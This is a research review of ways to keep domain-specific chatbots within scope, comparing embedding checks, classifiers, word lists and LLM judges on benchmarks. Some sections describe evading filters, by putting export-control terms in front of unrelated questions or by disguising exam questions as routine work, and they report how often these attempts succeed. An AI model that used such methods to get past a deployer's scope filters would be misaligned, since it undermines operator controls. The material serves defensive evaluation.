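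The 16 knowledge bases covered COVID-19 vaccines, substance use and 14 other subjects, including chess, cooking, law and finance. For each one, half of the questions were on its subject and half were on other subjects. The researchers also tested the COVID-19 checks on 201 of the hostile messages that users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, had sent to VIRA, a public chatbot that answered questions about the vaccines. They labelled each message by hand because the knowledge base could answer some of them. For this test, they had trained the checks on ordinary vaccine questions and on attacks that GPT-4o had written.

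The table gives accuracy when the researchers kept the directions with the most variation. It also includes a nearest-neighbour check that used all 768 numbers and flagged questions far from the known in-domain ones.

| Check | Average over 16 subjects | 4chan messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 0.909 | 0.682 |
| Cube | 0.902 | 0.766 |
| Box | 0.880 | 0.766 |
| Logistic regression | 0.951 | 0.582 |
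| Support vector machine | 0.952 | 0.597 |
| Gaussian mixture model | 0.924 | 0.607 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.952 | 0.706 |

On ordinary questions the small classifiers did better than the geometric rules, as GovTech's results would suggest. But the nearest-neighbour check did as well as the best of these classifiers. It had a whole training set of in-domain questions, while GovTech's version had only six examples. A pharmacy with a few hundred real refill requests might therefore get good results from similarity alone, at least when off-task requests differ from refill requests as much as chess differs from cooking.

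The cube and the box score well ahead of the classifiers in the 4chan column, reversing the ranking, but probably because they flagged practically every message. They and an unrelated statistical method all scored exactly 0.766, or 154 out of 201, which is most likely the share of messages that were out of domain. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues note that most of the test messages fell outside the regions the geometric rules had learned. In a related test on 4chan messages alone, the cube contained a training question for only 0.7% of them, so the rule flagged the rest by default. The classifiers' scores of around 0.6 are still poor, because flagging everything would score higher.

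The classifiers performed worse whenever the out-of-domain messages differed from those in their training data. The support vector machine classified 98.5% of questions correctly when separating vaccine questions from those on other subjects, but it caught 74% of the 4chan messages and only 62% of the attacks by GPT-4o. Some of these attacks were about vaccines, such as "Do COVID vaccines install microchips?"

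### Small classifiers against LLM judges

The same team compared its Gaussian mixture model with GPT-4o as a judge on 300 texts. Half were vaccine questions that GPT-4o had reworded to share as few words as possible with the originals, and half were 4chan messages. They tried several prompts for the judge and reported the results of the best one.

| | Out-of-domain messages caught (of 150) | In-domain questions wrongly flagged (of 150) | Correct overall (of 300) |
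|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture model | 48 | 16 | 182 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 89 | 24 | 215 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues describe the overall accuracy as comparable, which is too favorable to their method, since the judge caught nearly twice as many out-of-domain messages. They acknowledge that their method can't replace the judge when recall is the priority. Its advantage is speed. Once a question has been embedded, the classifier takes about 26 millionths of a second, while the call to GPT-4o took 3.2 seconds.

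Both recall figures may be too low. The researchers had hand-labelled only the 201 messages in the earlier test, and here they seem to have counted every 4chan message as out of domain, so some of the misses could be questions the knowledge base could answer. The relevance ratings that people gave the assistant's answers fit this explanation, averaging 4.54 out of 5 for out-of-domain messages the classifier let through and 4.04 for those it caught.

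In the GovTech results, by contrast, trained classifiers slightly outperformed the judge. Two differences between the studies could explain this. GovTech fine-tuned whole language models on a very large dataset, whereas the Gaussian mixture model is a simple statistical model of a few coordinates. GovTech also tested its classifiers on requests written by the same model that wrote their training data, while the Gaussian mixture model was trained on attacks written by GPT-4o and tested on real ones.

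Simple classifiers can match a language-model judge when suitable labelled data are available. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (2026) describes a voice assistant that must separate intended from unintended input. Six classifiers that took embeddings as input had F1 scores of at least 0.818, the best language model's score. The classification step took less than 14 milliseconds, compared with 184 to 1,661 milliseconds for the language models.

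### Word lists in the same test

Neither GovTech nor Triantafyllopoulos's team tested a word list. A search of research preprints found no study that ran a plain word list and a trained classifier on the same scope data. Some studies come close. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) includes a keyword filter and a general-purpose classifier among its baselines, but the task is to detect harmful prompts. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) compares allowlists and blocklists for scope, but its lists contain intents for a language model to interpret, so the check doesn't depend on particular words.

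The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Topic Matching in the Wild* (Rahbar, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Dialpad, whose call-centre software monitors customer calls and shows the human agent a coaching card when a certain topic comes up. The study tested three ways of recognising the topic, but none was a trained classifier. The data were 2,655 pairs of a customer's utterance and a topic, from 11 companies. Three people labelled each pair, and about 24% were matches.

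The word lists were the ones the companies' systems used, with 3,658 phrases for 173 topics, about 21 per topic. A list for refund requests, for example, might contain "refund", "money back" and "reimburse". Matching ignored filler words and differences in punctuation. The table shows the best result for each method.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.850 | 0.625 | 0.721 |
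| Embedding similarity | 0.689 | 0.731 | 0.708 |
| Language model (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.866 | 0.829 | 0.847 |

The word list did slightly better than the best of six embedding models. It found fewer of the matches but was right more often when it reported one. The language model beat the word list mainly by recognising paraphrases that weren't on it.

"Positive" here means that the utterance is about the topic, so what an error does to a scope check depends on how the deployer uses the list. If the pharmacy bans the topic, the list works as a foreign-word list and misses 375 of every 1,000 requests about it. If the topic is the assistant's whole job, the list works as a domain-word list and wrongly flags 375 of every 1,000 legitimate requests, but lets through only about 35 of every 1,000 others. The corresponding figures are 269 and about 100 for embedding similarity, and 171 and about 40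 for the language model.

Embedding similarity worked better with the list of phrases than with a sentence describing the topic (0.708 against 0.660), while Gemini 3 Flash did better with the sentence (0.847 against 0.793). A pharmacy using embedding similarity should therefore probably supply typical customer phrases, and keep its scope description for an LLM judge.

Two things limit how far these results apply to a chat assistant. The utterances were automatic transcripts of speech with about 14% of words wrong, and a list can't match a word that was transcribed wrongly, so word lists might do better on typed messages. The comparison also measured whether an utterance was about a topic, which is easier for a word list than telling apart two tasks within the topic.

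A word list that is accurate enough is hard to beat on speed and price. The matching took too little time to register, while Gemini 3 Flash typically took 1.7 seconds per decision and cost $0.55 per 1,000 decisions. But a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, came close to the best result, with an F1 of 0.833. It took about a third of a second per decision and cost one cent per 1,000.

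## Tests with out-of-scope requests from the same subject area

Most out-of-scope requests in the laboratory comparisons came from another subject, such as a request to debug Python code sent to a travel assistant. These are far requests. Near-miss requests, which share the agent's subject and often its words, are usually harder to catch. Suppose a bank's assistant can say how much a customer owes on a bill, but not when the payment is due:

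- "How much is my electricity bill?" is in scope.
- "When is my electricity bill due?" is a near miss.
- "What's on TV tonight?" is a far request.

Researchers studied out-of-scope requests before large language models became common, as part of intent detection. An intent is a task the user wants done, such as checking a bank balance. An intent classifier assigns each request to one of the intents a system supports, and a request that fits none of them is out of scope.

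### CLINC150

*An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced CLINC150, the standard test set, which is built from requests written by paid online workers. CLINC150 has 22,500 in-scope requests covering 150 intents in 10 subject areas, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing". When the researchers asked workers for out-of-scope requests, only about 69% of the results fell outside all 150 intents.

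The study tried three ways of detecting out-of-scope requests:

- **Extra class:** The classifier learns "out of scope" as a 151st intent from labelled examples.
- **Threshold:** The classifier learns only the 150 intents, and the system flags a request if the highest probability falls below a threshold.
- **Two stages:** One classifier decides whether the request is in scope, and another picks the intent.

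The table compares BERT, a fine-tuned language model, with a support vector machine whose only input is which words a request contains. The support vector machine is the study's closest method to a vocabulary check, although it learns a weight for each word from data.

| Classifier | Method | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based | Extra class | 91.0% | 14.5% |
| Word-based | Threshold | 88.2% | 18.0% |
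| BERT | Extra class | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| BERT | Threshold | 96.2% | 52.3% |

BERT with an extra class wrongly flagged at most 3.1% of in-scope requests but let through about 60% of the out-of-scope ones. The 3.1% is an upper bound because it can also include in-scope requests assigned the wrong intent. With 250 out-of-scope training examples instead of 100, its recall rose to 59.2%. Rasa, a platform for building assistants, had the best recall in the study, 66.0%. The two-stage method never exceeded 52.8%.

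The thresholds explain some of the misses. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best validation score across all intents, and "out of scope" counted as just one intent. Out-of-scope requests therefore had little influence on the choice, even though the researchers considered missing one worse than a false alarm.

Newer models do better. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) tested a word-based classifier, a fine-tuned RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) and Claude Haiku 4.5 on CLINC150. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, received only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope". The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's recall and F1 figures.

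| Check | Out-of-scope recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 36.4% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 58.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.6% | 3.5% |

Without any training examples, Haiku caught far more out-of-scope requests than RoBERTa, but it also raised about 158 false alarms on 4,500 in-scope requests, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. A looser threshold might have narrowed the gap.

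### Near misses in banking

In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) checked how many of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests would fall within the subject area of a more specialised assistant. Of the 100 they examined, four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards. A bank that relied on CLINC150 to test its check would mostly measure how well it catches requests unrelated to banking.

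The researchers therefore made their own near misses by withholding intents. They treated five of CLINC150's 15 banking intents as out of scope, choosing ones that resembled the other ten. For example, checking the amount of a bill stayed in scope, but asking for its due date did not. They did the same for credit cards. They also withheld 27 randomly chosen intents from the 77 in Banking77, a set of customer questions about banking.

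They then fine-tuned five models on a few examples of each in-scope intent, with no out-of-scope examples, and used the threshold method. The table shows results for RoBERTa, generally the best of the five, with ten training examples per intent. The false-alarm rates are approximations calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test set | Near misses caught | False alarms | Far requests caught | False alarms |
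|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking | 86% | 23% | 96% | 9% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 84% | 19% | 95% | 12% |
| Banking77 | 79% | 34% | 94% | 17% |

The false-alarm rates differ within a row because the researchers tuned a separate threshold for each kind of request. In every set, RoBERTa detected fewer out-of-scope requests from the same subject area than from other areas, even though its threshold for same-area requests wrongly rejected more legitimate requests.

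With five training examples per intent, BERT caught 91% of the near misses in Banking77, compared with 79% for RoBERTa. But BERT also wrongly flagged about 70% of the in-scope requests, so recall alone would be misleading here.

The threshold was hard to set because RoBERTa's confidence scores for near misses overlapped with its scores for in-scope requests. Its scores for far requests were mostly lower than its in-scope scores. Even with all the available training data, RoBERTa still assigned near misses to particular in-scope intents.

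Zhang and colleagues suspected that shared words caused these errors, so they blanked out the five words that each of the most frequently confused pairs of intents shared most often. For bill amounts and due dates, these included "bill", "pay" and "due". RoBERTa still confused most of the pairs. It assigned one question about a water bill to the bill-amount intent with a confidence of 0.84, although little remained of the question except "what day" and "my water". This suggests that removing shared vocabulary would not solve the problem for a trained classifier. However, RoBERTa had not been trained on requests with so many blanks, so its confidence on them may be a poor guide to how it classifies normal sentences.

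### Near misses that the classifier has seen

A deployer who can predict related but out-of-scope requests could add them to the training data. Qian, Qi and colleagues at IBM tested this in *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023). They work on a platform that more than 10,000 business customers use to build assistants, and those customers expect an assistant to recognise related topics that it doesn't support.

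One of the paper's examples is a phone shop whose assistant recognizes "galaxy" as a product name. A sentence about gas, dust and stars in a galaxy contains the word but is unrelated to phones. A question about the latest Galaxy model is about phones, but it is still out of scope if the assistant can take orders but not discuss new models. A check using a domain-word list that contains "galaxy" would pass both.

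The team compared two methods on public datasets. One was the extra-class method. The other, which IBM deployed, discounts the classifier's confidence in several steps:

1. An intent classifier gives its confidence that the request belongs to each supported intent.
2. A similarity search finds the training example closest to the request and measures the distance.
3. The system reduces the classifier's confidence according to that distance, and reduces it further if the closest example is out of scope.
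4. If the remaining confidence is below a threshold (0.2 by default), the system treats the request as out of scope.

| Method | Near misses caught | Far requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| Discounted confidence | 80.8% | 71.4% |

With the extra class, near misses were much easier to catch than far requests, the opposite of Zhang's result. The near misses in the test came from the same withheld intents as those in the training data, so the classifier had been trained on similar requests. The training data contained few or no far requests. Discounting was much better at catching these, but it lowered in-scope accuracy by two to four percentage points. Only 8 of the 13 test sets contained far requests, so the two columns average over different datasets. This makes the comparison between kinds of request less reliable than the comparison between methods.

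For the pharmacy, this means a few hundred labelled requests for a diagnosis could teach a classifier to catch more requests of that kind. Those examples might not help it with a question about mixing tablets and alcohol, and it could still fail to flag the birthday party request.

Qian and colleagues also ran their method on a tenth of live traffic for several months. The top confidence score changed by less than 10% for over 85% of requests. This reassured IBM that the new method wouldn't disrupt its customers' assistants, but the figure doesn't measure how many out-of-scope requests the method caught.

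### Reading the model's internal activity

Labelled near misses are often unavailable, so some methods learn only from in-scope examples. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, by Elias Shaheen and Avi Mendelson of the Technion, looks at what happens inside a language model while it processes a request. A language model handles text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The method works as follows:

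1. It runs the request through Gemma 2, an open-weight Google model, and records the activations at each layer.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained in advance, translates each layer's activations into about 16,000 features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts, such as company acquisitions.
3. The method averages the features over the whole request, drops those that are common in all kinds of text, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer.
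4. From the in-scope examples, it counts how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next.
5. A new request gets a high score if its combinations of features were rare in the in-scope examples.

In step 4, let C(i, j) be the number of in-scope examples in which feature i is active in one layer and feature j in the next, and let N(i) be the sum of C(i, j) over all j. The estimated probability of moving from i to j is

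p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

where D is the number of features and α is a small constant that keeps unseen combinations from having a probability of zero. The score is the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared this with a likelihood-ratio check, which measures whether a text is more probable under a copy of the model fine-tuned on in-scope text than under the original. The table gives ROC-AUC for versions of Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The far tests treated online discussion posts as in scope and four other collections, including film reviews, as out of scope. The other tests split a single dataset by category.

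| Test | Activations, 2B | Activations, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far (four collections) | 0.92–0.99 | 0.95–0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| News categories (average) | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Assistant requests (SNIPS) | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| CLINC150 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The likelihood ratio was better on every far test, but the activation method was clearly better on news. On CLINC150, the activation method did badly with the smaller model: to catch 95% of out-of-scope requests, it would have had to flag 83% of in-scope ones, compared with 48% for the larger model. The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.0127 for the smaller model, marked with an unexplained asterisk. This is hard to believe, since random guessing would score about 0.18 on CLINC150's usual test set.

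Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the fall to features that are too coarse. CLINC150's 150 intents are narrow tasks, and many activate the same broad concepts, so their patterns look alike. The larger model may represent finer distinctions. The breadth of the scope probably matters too, because when ten subject areas are in scope, the in-scope examples contain so many combinations of features that few requests look unusual.

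A coarse set of features would be a serious problem for the pharmacy, because a refill request and a request for a diagnosis both involve medicines. The good results on news don't show whether the features are fine enough to separate such requests, because business and technology are different subjects. Some of the method's misses were technology articles about company earnings, which could reasonably count as business news.

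### Drawing boundaries around known intents

A similarity check can also learn from in-scope examples alone. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, use MiniLM, an embedding model with only 22 million parameters. People can express the same intent in quite different ways, so the method divides each intent's examples into two clusters. It draws a boundary around each cluster at a radius of

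r = μ + λσ

where μ is the average distance of the examples from the cluster's centre, σ is the standard deviation of those distances, and λ sets how generous the boundary is. A request is in scope if it falls inside any boundary.

The radius depends on how varied the examples are, whereas many similarity checks use a fixed threshold. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) examined nine fixed cosine thresholds that ranged from 0.30 to 0.95 and were used for various decisions in agent software.

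Xu's team treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents in each dataset as in scope and withheld the rest. All the withheld Banking77 intents are about banking, so requests with those intents are out of scope but from the same subject area. The table gives F1 for out-of-scope requests.

| Intents in scope | CLINC150 | Banking77 | Banking77, best earlier method | Banking77, flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
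| 25% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

The last column is a calculation, not a result from the paper. It shows that the high scores in the first row are less impressive than they look, because about three quarters of those requests were out of scope. The last row is the strongest evidence for the method, because an F1 of 0.86 when only a quarter of requests are out of scope implies a recall of at least 76% and a false-alarm rate of at most about 11%.

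The full system was less accurate on in-scope requests. With 75% of Banking77's intents in scope, its F1 for those intents was 0.70, versus 0.86 for the best earlier method. Since the false-alarm rate was at most about 11%, most of this shortfall must come from the later stage that picks an intent, which a pure scope check doesn't need. A bigger concern is that Xu and colleagues used some out-of-scope examples to set λ, so a deployer without any would have to guess its value.

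In *OpenAutoNLU*, Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026) also tested their software on Banking77, but with only about as many out-of-scope requests as one large intent has examples. Having so few lowers the F1 score for out-of-scope requests, which was 0.43. Adding labelled out-of-scope examples to the training data reduced it to 0.36. The test mixed requests from withheld banking intents with requests from another dataset and random letters. The paper doesn't give separate results for these groups, so the score doesn't show how many requests from the withheld banking intents the software caught.

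### Near misses and LLM judges

Early LLM judges did poorly on out-of-scope requests from the same subject area. In *Beyond the Known*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, a list of supported intents and asked it to identify requests that fitted none of them. The table shows its recall on withheld intents.

| Intents in scope | CLINC150 (10 subjects) | Banking77 (1 subject) |
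|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 39% |
| 50% | 37% | 22% |
| 75% | 33% | 16% |

The best trained detectors caught over 85% of the withheld Banking77 requests at each level. ChatGPT tended to assign an unsupported request to the most similar intent on its list, and a longer list gave it more intents to choose from. In a separate test with 20 withheld intents, its recall fell from 73% with 5 supported intents to 32% with 40. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that language models also got worse at detecting out-of-scope requests when each intent covered a broader range of requests.

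These results probably underestimate current judges. Haiku 4.5 did well on CLINC150 when its list included all 150 intents, but Rodrigues and Vas didn't test it on withheld intents from a single subject. The pharmacy case should also be easier than Banking77, because it covers only two narrow tasks and its description can explicitly exclude medical advice.

### Implications for each kind of check

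The evidence on vocabulary checks is indirect. In the experiments, word-based classifiers missed most of the out-of-scope requests in CLINC150, but no experiment tested a word list on near misses, the out-of-scope requests from the same subject area. A list would do worse on near misses because they share its words, but this is an inference and won't hold for every task. *RuleChef* (2026), a paper on a tool for writing classification rules, notes that keywords easily identify some Banking77 intents, such as questions about exchange rates, but not others, such as a payment to a beneficiary that the bank doesn't allow. A bank could therefore block exchange-rate questions with a list of words from outside the agent's task, if it knew in advance that customers would ask them.

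Xu's results are direct evidence that embeddings can separate many banking tasks when a similarity check has examples of each supported task. Comparing a request with a short scope description would probably work less well, though this is an inference from GovTech's test, where cosine similarity did poorly even though the test was much easier. No one has measured how well the activation method handles out-of-scope requests from the same subject area.

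The most direct evidence is about trained classifiers. They catch most near misses of a kind they have seen before, but struggle with unfamiliar ones when they have few training examples. GovTech's classifiers learned mainly from off-topic requests like the Python example, so they may well miss requests for a diagnosis, but GovTech didn't report a separate test of near misses.

The LLM judge that tested poorly on near misses is now several generations old. A current judge with a precise scope description would plausibly do much better, but this is still an inference.

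Real near misses may also be harder to detect than those in any of these tests. The datasets consist mostly of short requests with one intent each, but a pharmacy customer can ask about a refill and swollen ankles in the same message. A check that gives the whole message one label will either block the refill request or let the medical question through.

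## What happens when domain terms are added to unrelated requests

A domain-word list passes an unrelated request that contains a listed term, whether the term was included accidentally or deliberately. Rzepka and colleagues tested whether embedding-based checks do better.

Their assistant answers questions about Japan's export controls, which restrict sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. They wanted a filter that could run on a laptop and keep strangers from using the language model behind the assistant for free. They tested only the filter and did not check whether the model would decline a reworded request.

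### The two checks

The researchers used 86 in-scope questions, such as "Where are laser oscillators regulated?" Real inquiries are too sensitive to use, so an expert who regularly handles such inquiries from academics wrote the questions. For contrast, the researchers took 86 unrelated questions, such as what kind of disorder ADHD is, from a Japanese collection that tests whether language models refuse requests.

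The **centroid check** averages the embeddings of the in-scope questions:

C = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e₈₆) / 86

It then computes the cosine similarity between this average and the embedding q of a new question:

S(q, C) = (q · C) / (‖q‖ ‖C‖)

The check refuses the question if S(q, C) is below a threshold T. The researchers chose the T that sorted the 172 training questions most accurately.

The **linear support vector machine** scales each question's embedding q to length 1 and gives it the score w · q + b. It refuses the question if the score is negative. Training sets the weights w and the constant b to make the gap between in-scope and unrelated questions as wide as possible.

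The study used five embedding models for both checks. Two are BERT models with about 110 million parameters each, and two others, multilingual-e5 and bge-m3, have about 560 million each. The largest is BGE-Multilingual-Gemma2, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence built from the nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

The researchers placed one to five export-control terms in front of each unrelated question. They picked the terms at random from 6,582 in a 360-page booklet by a Japanese trade body. Of the test questions, 34 were left over from the first collection and 336 came from a set that Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues (2025) describe in *AnswerCarefully*. That set has six handwritten questions for each of 56 categories of risk, such as disinformation and violence.

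Rzepka's team chose sensitive questions because they assumed these would be closer to trade security than ordinary questions, and so harder to refuse. The results may therefore not apply to ordinary requests, such as one for a Python script.

### How added terms can move an embedding

In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) found that a text's embedding is roughly a weighted sum of its sentences' embeddings. On average, the best-fitting sum accounted for about 88% of the variation in the full embedding. If loose terms behave like sentences, adding export-control terms to a question should move its embedding towards those of the export-control questions.

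Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with the centroid at (1, 0) and an unrelated question at (0, 1). The two are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. Suppose each added domain term adds (0.3, 0) to the question's embedding, and the check refuses anything with a similarity below 0.6.

| Added terms | Embedding | Similarity to centroid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 0 | Refuse |
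| 1 | (0.3, 1) | 0.29 | Refuse |
| 2 | (0.6, 1) | 0.51 | Refuse |
| 3 | (0.9, 1) | 0.67 | Pass |
| 5 | (1.5, 1) | 0.83 | Pass |

Adding domain terms to an unrelated request doesn't change what the user wants. The part of the embedding that represents the original question also stays the same, but it makes up a smaller share of the whole.

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness in document search. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, they gave embedding-based search models a choice between two texts for each question, one with the answer in the middle of unrelated material and one that repeated the name in the question without answering it. For example, when the question asked who publishes a video game, the second text repeated the game's title and said only that reviews were mixed. Even the best models chose the text with the answer less than 10% of the time. The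 texts were in English and the models were different from those in the Hokkaido study, but the result shows how strongly shared words can raise a similarity score.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so an added term can also move a question in directions unrelated to the centroid. Whether the question ends up closer to the centroid depends on the embedding model.

### Refusals with added terms

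The table shows the share of the 336 unrelated questions that each check refused (its recall).

| Embedding model | Centroid, 1 term | Centroid, 5 terms | Support vector machine, 1 term | Support vector machine, 5 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 51% |
| Japanese BERT | 71% | 58% | 96% | 64% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% | 97% | 70% |
| Sentence-BERT | 78% | 20% | 89% | 57% |
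| multilingual-e5 | 55% | 9% | 98% | 68% |

The centroid check was sturdier than the support vector machine with only one of five embedding models, although Rzepka and colleagues conclude that it is the sturdier check. With that model, Gemma 2, the centroid check refused all 336 questions with five added terms, while the support vector machine refused 173. The support vector machine refused more with the other four models. With multilingual-e5, it refused 230 questions and the centroid check refused only 30. On average across all five models, the support vector machine refused 62% of the questions and the centroid check refused 43%.

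The 34-question set supports the conclusion slightly more strongly. With Japanese BERT and five terms, the centroid check refused 24 questions and the support vector machine refused 17. The support vector machine still did better with bge-m3, Sentence-BERT and multilingual-e5.

The researchers explain the Gemma 2 result by calling the centroid check a "purity filter". They say in-scope questions form a tight cluster, so any added text, even text about export controls, pushes a question away from it. The Gemma 2 figures fit this explanation, because refusals rose from 331 with one term to 336 with three or more. A string of technical terms may not resemble a question about them. But the explanation should also apply to other embedding models, and with three of them the centroid check's refusals fell steeply as the number of terms grew. With Japanese BERT, refusals fell at first and then levelled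 off.

They also argue that the centroid check measures distance from the domain's core, whereas the support vector machine relies on a learned boundary that an attacker can cross. But the centroid check has a boundary too. Once embeddings have length 1, both checks multiply each number in the embedding by a fixed weight, add up the results and compare the total with a cut-off. The centroid check takes its weights from the in-scope questions alone, though the researchers used the unrelated questions to set its cut-off.

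The position of that boundary could explain much of the Gemma 2 result. If the lowest similarity for an in-scope training question was 0.6 and the highest for an unrelated one was 0.3, any threshold between them would classify every training question correctly. In the two-dimensional example, a question with two added terms has a similarity of 0.51, so it would be refused at a threshold of 0.6 but accepted at 0.4. The paper doesn't report its thresholds or explain how they were chosen when several were equally accurate.

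Such a gap is plausible for Gemma 2. In BAAI's sample output, matching texts have similarities of about 0.5 and mismatched ones about 0. By contrast, similarities from *multilingual e5 base*, a relative of the e5 model in the study, mostly fall between 0.7 and 1, according to its documentation. A narrow range puts related and unrelated questions closer together, although each added term may also shift the similarity less. The narrow range might explain why e5 did so badly with the centroid check, but nobody has tested this.

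Embedding models also differ in how much weight they give to the start of a text, which matters because the researchers always put the terms first. Lee and colleagues inserted meaningless filler into documents and compared each document's embeddings before and after. In the group of models that included bge-m3, filler equal to 20% of the content reduced the average similarity to 0.885 when placed at the beginning, but only to 0.963 at the end.

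*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) found a similar pattern in search. On passages of 500 to 1,024 words, bge-m3's score for ranking the right passage highly fell from 88.6 to 80.4 (out of 100) when the relevant part moved from the first third to the last. NV-Embed-v2, another embedding model, scored 87.4 and 88.1. Cross-encoders varied by less than one point, so they might also be less sensitive to where a user puts the added terms, but the Hokkaido study didn't include one. The questions in that study were much shorter than these passages, so position may matter less there.

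### False alarms and word lists

The study reports only refusals of unrelated questions, so a check that refused every message would also score 100%. The Gemma 2 centroid check probably doesn't refuse everything. Its threshold had to separate the in-scope half of the training questions from the rest, and refusing everything would have misclassified that half.

But nobody knows how often the check would refuse a new in-scope question, because the researchers used all 86 in-scope questions for training. Holding some back for testing would have given only a rough answer. If the check accepted all 20 of 20 held-back questions, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

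If the purity explanation is right, false alarms could be a problem. A researcher might list a laser, a vacuum pump and a spectrometer before asking whether any of them needs a licence. That question is in scope, but it begins with a string of technical terms, like the altered questions that the Gemma 2 check refused. Adding the same random terms to held-back in-scope questions would show whether the check refuses those too.

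The Japanese results also lack a baseline without added terms, since they begin at one. With one added term, the centroid check using multilingual-e5 missed 45% of the questions. It may have missed many of them without any added terms, so the study can't show how much the first term raised the miss rate.

Rzepka and colleagues dismiss keyword filters as too easy to get round but didn't test one. Some of the results can be predicted from how word lists work. A foreign-word list would refuse as many questions as before, because adding export-control terms doesn't remove the words it looks for. A domain-word list containing the whole booklet would refuse none of the altered questions, even if only one term were added.

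A shorter domain-word list would do better than that. If it held a tenth of the booklet's terms, the chance of five random terms all being absent from it would be 0.9⁵, or 59%, so it would still refuse about 59% of the questions it had refused before. The support vector machine's results with some of the embeddings were close to that. However, a shorter list would also wrongly flag more in-scope questions. It would also miss more out-of-scope questions in practice, because a person would probably use more common terms than a random draw from a technical booklet.

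The researchers propose training the support vector machine on questions with added terms. IBM's results on near misses suggest that this would help with the kinds of alteration in the training data but perhaps not with others. The researchers also propose running both checks and refusing a question if either flags it. With bge-m3 and five added terms, the combined check would refuse between 70% and 99% of the 336 questions, depending on how much the two checks' misses overlap. It would also raise at least as many false alarms as either check alone.

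Gemma 2 would be slow for a lightweight filter. It usually took about ten times as long to run as Sentence-BERT on the researchers' laptop.

### Unrelated questions in English

The researchers also translated the 34 questions into English and ran them through the checks, which they had trained only on Japanese. This time they added no domain terms, because they assumed an English-speaking attacker wouldn't know Japanese regulatory vocabulary.

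The support vector machine refused at least 33 of the 34 questions with every embedding model. The centroid check refused all 34 with Gemma 2, multilingual-e5 and Japanese BERT, 28 with bge-m3 and 27 with Sentence-BERT. Rzepka and colleagues take this as evidence that a scope transfers from one language to another with the strongest multilingual models.

Japanese BERT's perfect score shows why refusals alone can't establish that. Its developers trained it only on Japanese, so it may place all English text far from the Japanese questions. It could then refuse an English question about laser exports as readily as one about ADHD. The test contained no in-scope questions in English, so it can't show whether the model would accept them or reject all English text.

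## How well models keep to their scope when told or trained to

An agent's own model can still refuse an out-of-scope request that gets past a filter, so a separate check is worth adding only if the model doesn't refuse such requests reliably. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliably models refuse them.

### Exam questions put to specialised assistants

The researchers wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper, a travel-booking bot and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, and gave it a sentence to use when refusing. The test therefore measures how well models obey explicit restrictions, not how they behave when given only a job description.

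They ran each prompt on 20 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and asked three kinds of question:

- **Legitimate questions:** ChatGPT wrote 50 for each assistant, and three people agreed that every one was in scope.
- **Direct out-of-scope questions:** These were 3,351 questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to law.
- **Reworded out-of-scope questions:** A language model disguised the same exam questions as routine work for each assistant.

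With versions in English, Chinese and Hindi, each model faced over 220,000 questions.

The study combines the results in an operational safety score. Let A be the percentage of legitimate questions that the model accepts, and let R be the average of its refusal rates for direct and reworded questions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

S = 2AR / (A + R)

Qwen-3 235B, an Alibaba model, accepted 99.05% of legitimate questions in English. It refused 99.32% of direct exam questions but only 28.70% of reworded ones, so its average refusal rate (R) is 64.01%. Its score, the harmonic mean of its acceptance rate and R, is 77.77.

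The table shows English results for some of the open-weight models and for six closed models, which the researchers tested only in English.

| Model | Legitimate accepted | Direct refused | Reworded refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99% | 99% | 29% | 78 |
| Mistral 24B | 73% | 100% | 76% | 80 |
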